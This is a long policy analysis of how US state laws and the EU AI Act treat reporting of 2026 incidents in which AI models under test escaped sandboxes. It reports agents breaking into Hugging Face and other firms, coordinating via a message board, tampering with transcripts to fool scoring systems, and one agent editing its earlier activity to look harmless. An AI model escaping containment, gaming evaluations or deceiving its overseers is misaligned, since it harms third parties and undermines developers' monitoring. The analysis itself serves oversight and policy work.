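1. unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
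2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

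The Hugging Face break-in was a cyberattack by models that had evaded their developer's control and were acting without meaningful oversight. It still doesn't fit the second part of the definition, because nobody is known to have been hurt and damage of $1 billion seems out of the question. The injury conditions exclude even some very alarming events. For example, the first part would not cover a model copying its own weights to an outside server until somebody was hurt.

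Only the fourth part requires no actual harm, so it is the most likely to cover a test breach. Each of its several conditions would exclude some of the 2026 cases.

For deception to be reportable, the model has to deceive its own developer. After someone challenged its code, AISI's agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the people it was misleading worked on a public software project. Fooling AISI's monitors would not have met the requirement either, because AISI is not the developer. Any test that an outside firm runs and monitors has the same problem.

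The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, such as an exercise in which researchers ask the model to hide from a monitor. A capture-the-flag challenge is designed to bring out hacking, so if a model misled its developer's monitors during one, the exception probably wouldn't apply and the developer might have to report the deception. METR's finding that some transcripts from the Hugging Face case were spoofed could matter here if the agents spoofed them to mislead OpenAI.

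It is also hard to establish quickly that a model was being deceptive. After seven weeks of research, Anthropic still wasn't sure what Mythos 5 had believed, and SB 53 allows 15 days to report. Finally, the law gives no method for deciding whether an event demonstrates "materially increased" catastrophic risk. A regulator might point out that Anthropic raised its risk rating in August because of incidents like this one.

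The 15-day reporting period starts with "discovering" the incident, but the law doesn't specify whether that means finding the event or concluding that it qualifies as reportable. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The developer can correct mistakes later by filing an amended report.

The report is short and gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The last item suggests that legislators expected some reports about unreleased models.

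The high threshold seems deliberate. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the purpose as tracking "severe or high-risk events".

### What California may publish

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal where both developers and members of the public can file reports. If a model broke into a company's systems, that company could therefore report the incident itself.

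The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may get versions with trade secrets removed. Nobody outside these bodies can check whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed anything about the 2026 break-ins.

That may change slightly with the first yearly report on critical safety incidents, which the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists as due on 1 January 2027. The report will contain only anonymous totals, but a total of zero would suggest that neither company thought the law covered its break-ins, or that officials had not yet reviewed any reports.

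### Other duties in the California law

Three other parts of SB 53 might apply to smaller events. First, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that promised in its framework to record every boundary violation would break the law if it failed to do so. Legal enforcement makes a clear threshold in a framework more valuable to the public, but it also gives developers a reason to leave precise thresholds out.

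Second, every three months by default, these large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summary could reasonably include a pattern of sandbox escapes, although the law doesn't require this.

Third, the law protects employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company has broken this law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The definition of a critical safety incident is slightly wider here because it includes theft of model weights that leads to property damage. These provisions would not protect an employee who disclosed that a model had fetched a manual page, because the company had no duty to report it.

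Smaller developers must report critical safety incidents too, but the fines apply only to large ones.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois use the same four-part definition as California, almost word for word. The differences are mainly in the deadlines and penalties.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
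| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First yearly summary | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

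The New York details are from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois details are from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is the engrossed text of SB 315 from before final passage. The governor signed the law on 6 July (Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*). Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency* gives the same deadlines and recipients for the signed law as the engrossed text.

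The "reasonable belief" test improves on California's wording because a developer can't delay the deadline by postponing its conclusion that an incident occurred. Anthropic had found three incidents by 24 July. If these had qualified under a law like New York's, Anthropic would have had to report them by about 27 July. It published its account on 30 July.

Under either wording, the deadline does not start while nobody has looked for a violation. For Anthropic's January break-in, it would have started only in August. A developer that monitors its tests poorly therefore has longer to report than one that monitors them well.

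New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* contrasts this with SB 53, which has no such express limit. The limit makes little difference for a released model, since people in New York will use it. But it might exclude a research model that never left a company's computers in California.

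Illinois has added yearly independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the engrossed text, the audits start in 2028 and cover the developer's safety framework and related publications, but not its incident reports. The framework must describe how the company identifies critical safety incidents, so an auditor could ask to see that process in practice. This might reveal a monitoring gap before a serious breach occurs.

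### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The AI Act's definition is broader than California's in some ways, because it has no minimum of 50 people or $1 billion. European Commission's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
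- an infringement of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, whose effects could spread across the EU. Providers must report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

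The Act doesn't define "undue delay" for these models, but a voluntary code of practice does. Developers can follow the code or show in some other way that they comply, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set these limits for the initial report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

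| What the model led to | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The developer must then update the authorities every four weeks until it resolves the incident, send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep the documents for at least five years. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers who sign the code must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give outsiders a clear way to report them.

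These follow-up rules would suit test breaches well because developers' accounts of a breach can change. Anthropic changed its explanation of its break-ins after seven weeks, and OpenAI's description of the relay account changed between July and its later technical report. A required update every four weeks would have given an authority each correction. California lets developers amend their reports but doesn't require them to.

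Under the code, a report on a serious incident should include any connected patterns the developer has noticed while monitoring its model after release, such as data on near misses. If no serious incident has happened, the code doesn't require the developer to report near misses, however many there are.

The Commission has said more about incidents under other parts of the Act. Its draft guidance of September 2025 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, and expressly excludes general-purpose models (European Commission (2025)). According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission considers it essential for providers to document relevant information before a serious incident, because warning signs are scattered and easily lost or overwritten. This is a good argument for a low recording threshold, though the Commission hasn't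 set one for model tests.

### Applying the laws to three test events

The table shows how these laws apply to three events, assuming for now that the AI Act covers models under test. The first is the fetched manual page. In the second, a model finds a stranger's login details on the internet, opens the account and only reads what is there. In the third, it breaks into an outside company and copies customer data, but injures no one and causes far less than $1 billion in damage.

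| Event | California § 22757.11(d), New York § 1420(4), Illinois Section 5 | EU AI Act, Article 3(49) |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended network call that changes nothing | No report. Parts 1 to 3 require harm, and part 4 requires deception | No report. The call leads to none of the four harms |
| Read-only login to a stranger's account | No report under parts 1 to 3. **Unclear** under part 4 if the model also deceived its developer | **Unclear.** Point (c), on fundamental rights, may apply if the account held personal data |
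| Intrusion into an outside company | No report under parts 1 to 3. **Unclear** under part 4 if the model also deceived its developer | **Unclear.** Point (c) may apply to the customer data, and point (d) if the harm to property was serious |

The three state laws treat the last two events the same way, although the intrusion is worse. Under part 4, reporting depends on how the model behaved towards its developer and what this shows about catastrophic risk, not on what it did to the victim. A developer would therefore have less to report if its model openly broke into ten companies, explaining each step in its written reasoning, than if it hid a single break-in.

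It is unclear whether the AI Act requires the developer to report the case of the stranger's account. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so reading someone's private messages without permission looks like the kind of event that point (c) should cover. But data-protection obligations fall mainly on organisations that decide how and why to use personal data, and it is unclear whether a developer takes on those obligations when its model reads a mailbox by accident. If point (c) applies, the code allows 15 days to report.

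The Act and the code treat intrusions like this one differently. The code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which implies that they count as serious incidents. But the Act doesn't list cyberattacks among its four harms, and a voluntary code can't add to a legal definition. A cautious developer would report within five days anyway. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July, so the limit would have expired on 25 July, four days after the company told the public.

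None of these laws comes close to requiring a report in the manual page case, even if the same thing happened a thousand times.

### Does the AI Act cover models still in testing?

The companies' best argument rests on Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they go on the market or into service, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If an unreleased model isn't legally a general-purpose model, the reporting duty in Article 55 doesn't apply to it.

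The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reads the two provisions this way in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. The European Commission does too, in a public explanation that says research and development before release "are not subject to this regulation".

The opposing argument starts from Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the development, release or use of their models. The Act's introductory text also mentions serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". This wording would have little purpose if development were always exempt. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (April 2025) already listed the Act's relevance during development as a source of uncertainty.

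The two sets of provisions can be partly reconciled. One could read the exemption as postponing a developer's duties until release, when the developer has to account for risks that arose during development. Under that reading, a test breach by a model that was later released would matter for its risk assessment, even if nobody had to report the breach when it happened. The exemption also covers only activity before release, so it gives much less protection when a developer retests a model that customers already use.

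It is harder to tell whether the AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into a system that is sold or put into service. Models used for purely internal processes are exempt, unless they pose systemic risk. A developer that relies heavily on an unreleased model for its own work might therefore be covered. However, the Act defines "putting into service" as supply for use in the EU, so use by staff in San Francisco may not count. A single test run probably isn't "use" in this sense, even in the EU.

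Two smaller provisions seem to be of limited help. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but a company that uses a research model to improve its products would struggle to show that science was the only purpose. The exemption for testing doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory in order to gather data. That definition doesn't include a model accidentally escaping onto the internet.

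The exemption is meant to avoid burdening research, according to the introductory text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. This made sense when the main danger came from how customers would use a finished product, but it fits badly with tests in which an unfinished model can attack third parties. A court still has to apply the text as written, and on that basis the companies probably have the better case about reporting breaches by unreleased models. The Commission's case seems stronger for risk assessment, where the Act explicitly mentions development. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 mainly deal with other matters, such as later deadlines for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)).

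### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission is now testing these arguments. It gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a few days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins. In October it sent both companies formal requests for information (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies but said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

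On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced an investigation.

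Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could then rely on the stronger part of its case and would not have to show that either company missed a deadline for reporting a serious incident. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. For a company with $500 million in sales, the threshold for California's large developer category, that would be $15 million, or 15 times California's maximum for one violation.

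A win for the Commission would establish that developers have to manage the risks of testing. It would not by itself create a duty to report near misses, because the definition of a serious incident would stay the same.

### Hacking and data-breach laws

The AI laws leave other legal duties in place. SB 53's obligations add to those in other laws, and New York and Illinois have the same rule. The AI Act's research exemption requires developers to follow the rest of EU law while they test.

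Hacking laws cover the most obvious wrong in these cases but don't require anyone to report it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act make it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Both were written for people, and a model can't be prosecuted. It would also be hard to prove that a developer intended a break-in when its staff believed the test was offline. Intent would be easier to prove if staff knew that models were getting out and let the tests continue. This gives a company a good legal reason to act on the first warning, but it may also discourage the company from keeping a written record of warnings.

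Data-breach laws usually require the breached organisation to report. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation responsible for personal data must tell the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell those people. US state laws generally require a business to notify people when someone obtains certain sensitive details about them.

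These laws can cover breaches that the AI laws leave out. If the stranger's account in the table belonged to a clinic and held patients' records, the clinic might have to notify the authorities even though the model only read the records. But it can't do so until it knows what happened, and two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. The developer's warning therefore starts the victim's 72 hours, and the people affected can't protect themselves while the developer waits.

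The developer may also have duties of its own if it stores transcripts as evidence, because a transcript of the clinic break-in would include any patient records the model read. The developer would need to keep enough of the transcript to show what happened while restricting access to those records.

### The letters of August 2026

In August 2026, without waiting for a report under the new laws, 15 Republican attorneys general warned OpenAI that its models' break-ins might have been illegal and told it to preserve its records of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports this warning, as well as letters in which Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware demanded more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their security.

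The letter's instruction to keep records may be its most useful part. None of the three state AI laws requires a developer to keep its test transcripts, and without them nobody could later establish what the agents did or what staff knew. But a letter can protect only records that still exist. This one also came after OpenAI's public disclosure, so it doesn't help with breaches that a company hasn't disclosed.

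### A broader definition that New York dropped

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have set a lower threshold. It would have required reports of "safety incidents", which eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* said could include alarming behaviour by the models themselves. That might have covered a model that escaped a sandbox without harming anyone. The March 2026 amendment repealed this version before it took effect and adopted California's definition instead.

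A single definition makes compliance simpler for developers and spares officials from reports about every odd thing a model does. But it also leaves three states with the same gap. If one of them had kept the broader wording, its officials might have received the first systematic data on test breaches, and the other states could have learned whether the reports were useful.

The laws provide ways to reconsider what must be reported, but the process is slow. Yearly reports in New York and Illinois can include recommended changes to any part of each state's law, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively. California's Department of Technology must review some definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. That review covers which models and developers the law applies to, but not what counts as a critical safety incident.

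## Who should be told, how soon and in how much detail

The AI laws let developers decide whether to report most test breaches, and they deal mainly with reports to governments. Others may also need to be told, because a government can't change a stranger's password or fix an evaluator's network. The table lists seven possible recipients of a report on a minor breach.

| Recipient | What it can do | Detail it needs | Main cost of telling it |
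|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the affected system | Change passwords, look for damage, warn its own customers | Account, times, and what the model read or changed | The message may later serve as evidence against the developer |
| Maker of a faulty tool | Fix the flaw for every user | Software version and steps to reproduce the flaw | An attacker may learn of the flaw before the fix is ready |
| Third-party evaluator | Correct the test environment and warn its other customers | Which exercise, and what access the testers expected | Very little |
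| Other developers | Check their own tests for the same fault | The cause and the evaluator's name, but not the victim's | Competitors learn something about test methods |
| Government institute or regulator | Compare developers and press the slow ones | Totals by cause and grade, with the number of runs | Staff time and possible enforcement |
| Independent investigator | Check whether the developer's account is right | Full transcripts, and access to staff and models | Weeks of work and exposure of trade secrets |
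| The public | Look for the same problem elsewhere and judge the developers | Totals, plus short accounts of unusual cases | Alarm, and victims whom readers can identify |

If an outside firm built the test in which a model fetched the manual page, that firm should be told individually, because it has a network setting to correct. Its other customers need to know about the setting too. For everyone else, the incident could just be included in a total count of events.

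### Owners and toolmakers

The owner of an affected system needs names, addresses and times much more than an explanation. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, neither company realized that they were dealing with the same event. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins, and its own investigation had found both the storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server. These matches connected the two investigations, although nobody yet understood why the agents had attacked.

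Until then, Hugging Face had treated the attack as the work of an unknown criminal. It had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If a developer delays warning the victim, it can therefore waste the victim's time and police time.

Owners can be hard to reach. Anthropic tried to notify all three affected organisations on 27 July, but had reached only two when it published three days later. Telling the service as well as the account holder can help, since the service can presumably disable an exposed login even if the account holder never replies.

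Makers of faulty tools usually get a private warning first. OpenAI's policy on flaws in other companies' software lists when it may publish them, such as when the maker agrees or there is credible evidence of exploitation. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of its package server software, about the flaw that had given agents administrator control. JFrog later released an update that fixed eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff, according to Willison.

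Failed attacks may be worth reporting to the maker too. The agent that tried to get online through the package server on 8 May failed, but others succeeded on 26 May. A report after the first attempt would have given JFrog up to 18 days to look for the weakness. But a software company may well give low priority to a report of an attack that didn't work.

### The evaluator that four developers shared

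Irregular's test environments were involved in break-ins by models from four developers. Anthropic named the firm on 30 July and OpenAI on 4 August. Meta followed a day later, saying it had learned of its case from Irregular and would publish a full retrospective (Infosecurity Magazine, *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*). Sabin (2026) reported the fourth case, Google's, in September in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

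| Developer | Outside organisations its models entered | How it found out | Public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four | Its own searches, in July and August | 30 July and 9 September |
| OpenAI | One | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | One | Irregular told it | 5 August |
| Google | Three | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

The nine break-ins may have had fewer than nine victims. Claude Opus 4.7, an OpenAI model and Gemini each attacked a real organisation because the organisation had the same name as a fictional target. If Irregular gave several developers the same exercise, models from different companies may have broken into the same firm.

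According to Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*, Irregular said that Meta's case had the same cause as Anthropic's. Irregular told Sabin much the same about Google's case. One fault therefore affected four customers, and sharing a report should help most in situations like this.

An obvious objection is that no reporting rule could have made Anthropic disclose the open connection before July, because nobody had noticed it.

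Sharing does let each developer learn from what the others discover, though. Suppose each developer had a 10% chance of noticing the fault in any month. A developer relying on itself would have had a 34% chance of finding out within four months (1 − 0.9^4). If all four shared what they noticed, the chance would have been 81% (1 − 0.9^16). This assumes that the developers were equally watchful and noticed things independently, which is optimistic, since they all seem to have believed that the tests were offline. Sharing would not have helped if none of them was looking.

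A low recording threshold would have made that 10% more realistic. A model has to make a first connection before it can break into a company over the internet, and that connection may be as ordinary as a request for a manual page. If any of the four developers had flagged one such request in January and told Irregular, the firm could probably have closed the gap before the break-ins of April and May.

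The report would also have had to state what access the testers expected. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and had different ideas of how the tests would run. Someone at Irregular might have thought it normal that "the model went online", but a report that "the model went online in a test we believed was offline" would have been much harder to dismiss.

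Once somebody had noticed, the companies told each other fairly quickly. Anthropic saw the first signs on Thursday 23 July and told Irregular on Monday 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on Wednesday 29 July. None of the nine identified break-ins is known to have happened during those six days, so a faster warning to Irregular's customers might have made no difference.

It might have made a difference at AISI, which was not part of this chain. By 24 July, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a real public registry during a test. The next day, AISI started the test in which Mythos 5, which had deliberately been given internet access, took most of the unsanctioned actions.

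A telephone call on the Friday would have taken Anthropic almost no effort. AISI might have gone ahead anyway, as it had after OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July, but Anthropic's warning would have concerned the same model that AISI was about to connect to the internet. This is a better argument for telling peers early than anything that happened among Irregular's customers, and it suggests that the warning should go to everyone who tests the model, whether or not they share a supplier.

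### Channels for warning other developers

Developers can already share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its information-sharing agreement, in place since 2025, covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. An evaluator's misconfigured network seems to fit under vulnerabilities, though the agreement was not written with misbehaving test models in mind.

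Neither Anthropic's July post nor OpenAI's August one mentions the Forum, and the warning OpenAI describes came from Irregular. Irregular deserves credit for passing it on within two days, but relying on a supplier to report its own mistake to customers is risky. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes a startup, trusted by leading developers, that suddenly had to defend its work in public. A firm in that position has strong reasons to fix the fault quietly.

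The Forum is also a club for developers. Evaluators such as AISI and Irregular would depend on a member to pass the warning on.

A confidential reporting body on the aviation model that Shrishak recommends could take short reports from developers, evaluators and individual employees. It would remove the names, group the reports by cause and send out alerts.

Two details of the aviation model would need changing. An alert about a faulty test environment is useless unless it names the firm that built the environment, so the body could hide only the identity of whoever reported the fault. Because the firm would have only a handful of customers, it could often guess who had reported it, so contracts should forbid retaliation. The alerts would also have to go out within a day or so, because a developer can run thousands of tests in a week.

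The body that collects reports should probably not run tests itself. AISI would be a natural choice in Britain, but in July it would have been collecting reports about its own incident. Aviation avoids a similar conflict because NASA, which collects safety reports, is independent of the regulator.

OpenAI said in August that it would bring together national AI institutes, evaluators and other developers to improve practices for risky tests, and would set up clearer ways for its partners to notify it of incidents. Irregular is writing a white paper on containment. These plans could lead to a shared channel for reporting new incidents, but a white paper is no substitute for one because it usually explains how to prevent a fault that has already happened.

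### What governments need

Governments need only a quarterly total of minor breaches from each developer, broken down by cause and grade. This would show if one developer's tests were getting online ten times as often as another's, and the authority could then ask that developer for individual cases.

A developer can report an incident to a government without telling the public. OpenAI had said that nobody has a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* responds that OpenAI has signed the EU code of practice, which sets reporting deadlines. It adds that those reports go only to authorities and that the code's categories don't cover a dormant wiki full of agents' posts. OpenAI's complaint is therefore mostly right about minor breaches.

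Government bodies can also be slow. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, the day before publishing. Few of the unsanctioned actions involved an OpenAI model, so the delay probably did little harm. But if OpenAI had been running a similar test that week, it would have wanted to know sooner.

### How long disclosure took in 2026

The table counts from the day somebody in the organisation knew about the event, which may be long after the event itself.

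| Event | First known | Directly affected parties told | Public told | Days from knowledge to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's link to the Hugging Face break-in | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 1 |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 6 |
| OpenAI's incident at Irregular | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August | 6 |
| AISI's incident | 28 July | OpenAI, on 3 August | 4 August | 7 |
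| Google's three break-ins | Late July | Date not given | 18 September | About 50 |
| OpenAI's alert of 27 June | 27 June | JFrog, on 6 July | 26 August | 60 |
| OpenAI's message board and disallowed internet access | About 26 May | Not reported | In outline on 5 August, in full on 26 August | 71 to 92 |

The organisations that published within a week were reporting events they already considered serious. OpenAI took one day to publish, but it had little choice, because Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier and was looking for the culprit.

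OpenAI took two to three months to publicly disclose the warning signs. Its staff described some of the May activity at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August, and the technical report gave a fuller account three weeks later. By then the warnings could help other developers only with future incidents. A short notice in early June that agents were leaving one another messages on a package server might have prompted another company to check its own server. It would also have required someone at OpenAI to write down what was happening.

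Google had decided not to disclose the break-ins publicly, and confirmed them only after about 50 days, when The Wall Street Journal was about to report them. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google told the affected companies but considered public disclosure unnecessary. According to Willison, Google's reasons were that Gemini had harmed nobody and had stopped each time it detected that it was in a real company's systems.

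Google's position has some merit, since everyone who had to change a password knew, Irregular had fixed the fault, and Anthropic had already described it publicly. But Google's silence distorted the public record. On 10 August the OECD's incident monitor published *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), which lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but not Google. Anyone who used that entry to count the affected developers would have been wrong for more than five weeks. Google's rule, which is based on harm and whether the model stopped, would also keep most minor breaches secret permanently.

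### How OpenAI's account grew

In its first post, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its models GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. In a 28 July update, it said that the second model was a research prototype never meant for release, named the package software and disclosed the four outside accounts. On 4 August OpenAI added the incidents at Irregular and AISI, and the next day its staff talked about the message board. In its technical report of 26 August, it added the June alert and the decision to let the test continue.

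Much of this growth is to be expected in an honest investigation. OpenAI knew little on 21 July and said its findings were preliminary. If it had waited until it understood everything, Hugging Face's users would have spent five more weeks not knowing who had attacked the site.

Some early statements were accurate but easy to misread. On 28 July OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The later report disclosed that on 19 July agents using a different internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own package server. Those agents had not attacked Hugging Face, so the July statement was true, but a reader could have concluded that the problem was confined to one unusual prototype.

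OpenAI also said in July that it had found no other activity of comparable severity or scale. This did not rule out many smaller breaches, and outsiders found several. In September, three of the researchers who had discovered agents' posts on a German wiki reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation then searched its own sites and found edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and hundreds of thousands of data queries.

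In early October Willison quoted a report from the Australian parliament that referred to a "Medicare breach" involving OpenAI, Medicare being Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Mr. Kwon, said the company had since added monitoring so that staff could immediately stop training if models went online in ways they shouldn't. This suggests that the breach happened during training. If so, a disclosure rule limited to pre-release tests might have missed it, even though people would want to know about a breach affecting a government health service.

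After the wiki report, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing misalignment incidents, as Gizmodo reported. The process it announced on 16 September has three tracks. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI will publish cases that are ready within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, will take longer, with no fixed deadline. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends.

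Six business days after the 26 May sighting would have been 3 June, more than five weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, cases that affect outsiders will tend to be on the slowest track. Publishing slowly is acceptable, since a victim may need time to repair its systems, but only if the victim is told immediately and privately. OpenAI should set a deadline for the initial notice on the third track, even if the full account has none.

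The process favours transparency when an incident's significance is uncertain, which is the right default for precursors. It still depends on an employee deciding to flag the case.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

An independent investigator could check whether a developer's account leaves out anything important. The review of the Hugging Face incident was the first large trial of this. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

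The original plan was for two days, from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI invited METR back twice in August, first to answer METR's questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data and then to supply a more complete set. METR eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main board. It took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments.

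METR substantially corrected the public account. OpenAI had said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret flags for any of their tasks. They reasoned that the scoring system might check how they had obtained the flags, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked and how to fool it. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

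Prevention depends on what the agents were trying to do. Hiding the answers better would have helped if they had been after the answers. Because they were trying to deceive the scorer, developers should also worry about what agents do to their own transcripts. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, though always to fool the scoring system rather than people.

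OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts the team read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the May training incidents, OpenAI's response and the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. The review therefore can't explain why people let the test continue in June, which matters more for setting an escalation threshold than why agents joined the attack.

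OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the team paraphrased some of the rest. The report states at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. This disclosure is useful because readers learn something about the redactions without seeing them. The team also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and describes those agents as often unreliable.

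Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt given to the agents and was less technical than Hugging Face's account. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to confirm its claims. METR's report came out the same day, and a casual reader could easily have taken it as an endorsement of OpenAI's.

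METR needs good relations with developers, and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

METR's own proposal is more ambitious. Developers would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests starting with narrower ones to establish the basic facts.

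None of this makes sense when a model has only fetched a single manual page. An investigator could instead read a random sample of the minor breaches a developer has recorded, and some of the warnings its reviewers dismissed. A few days of this a year might be enough to tell whether the developer was reporting its totals honestly.

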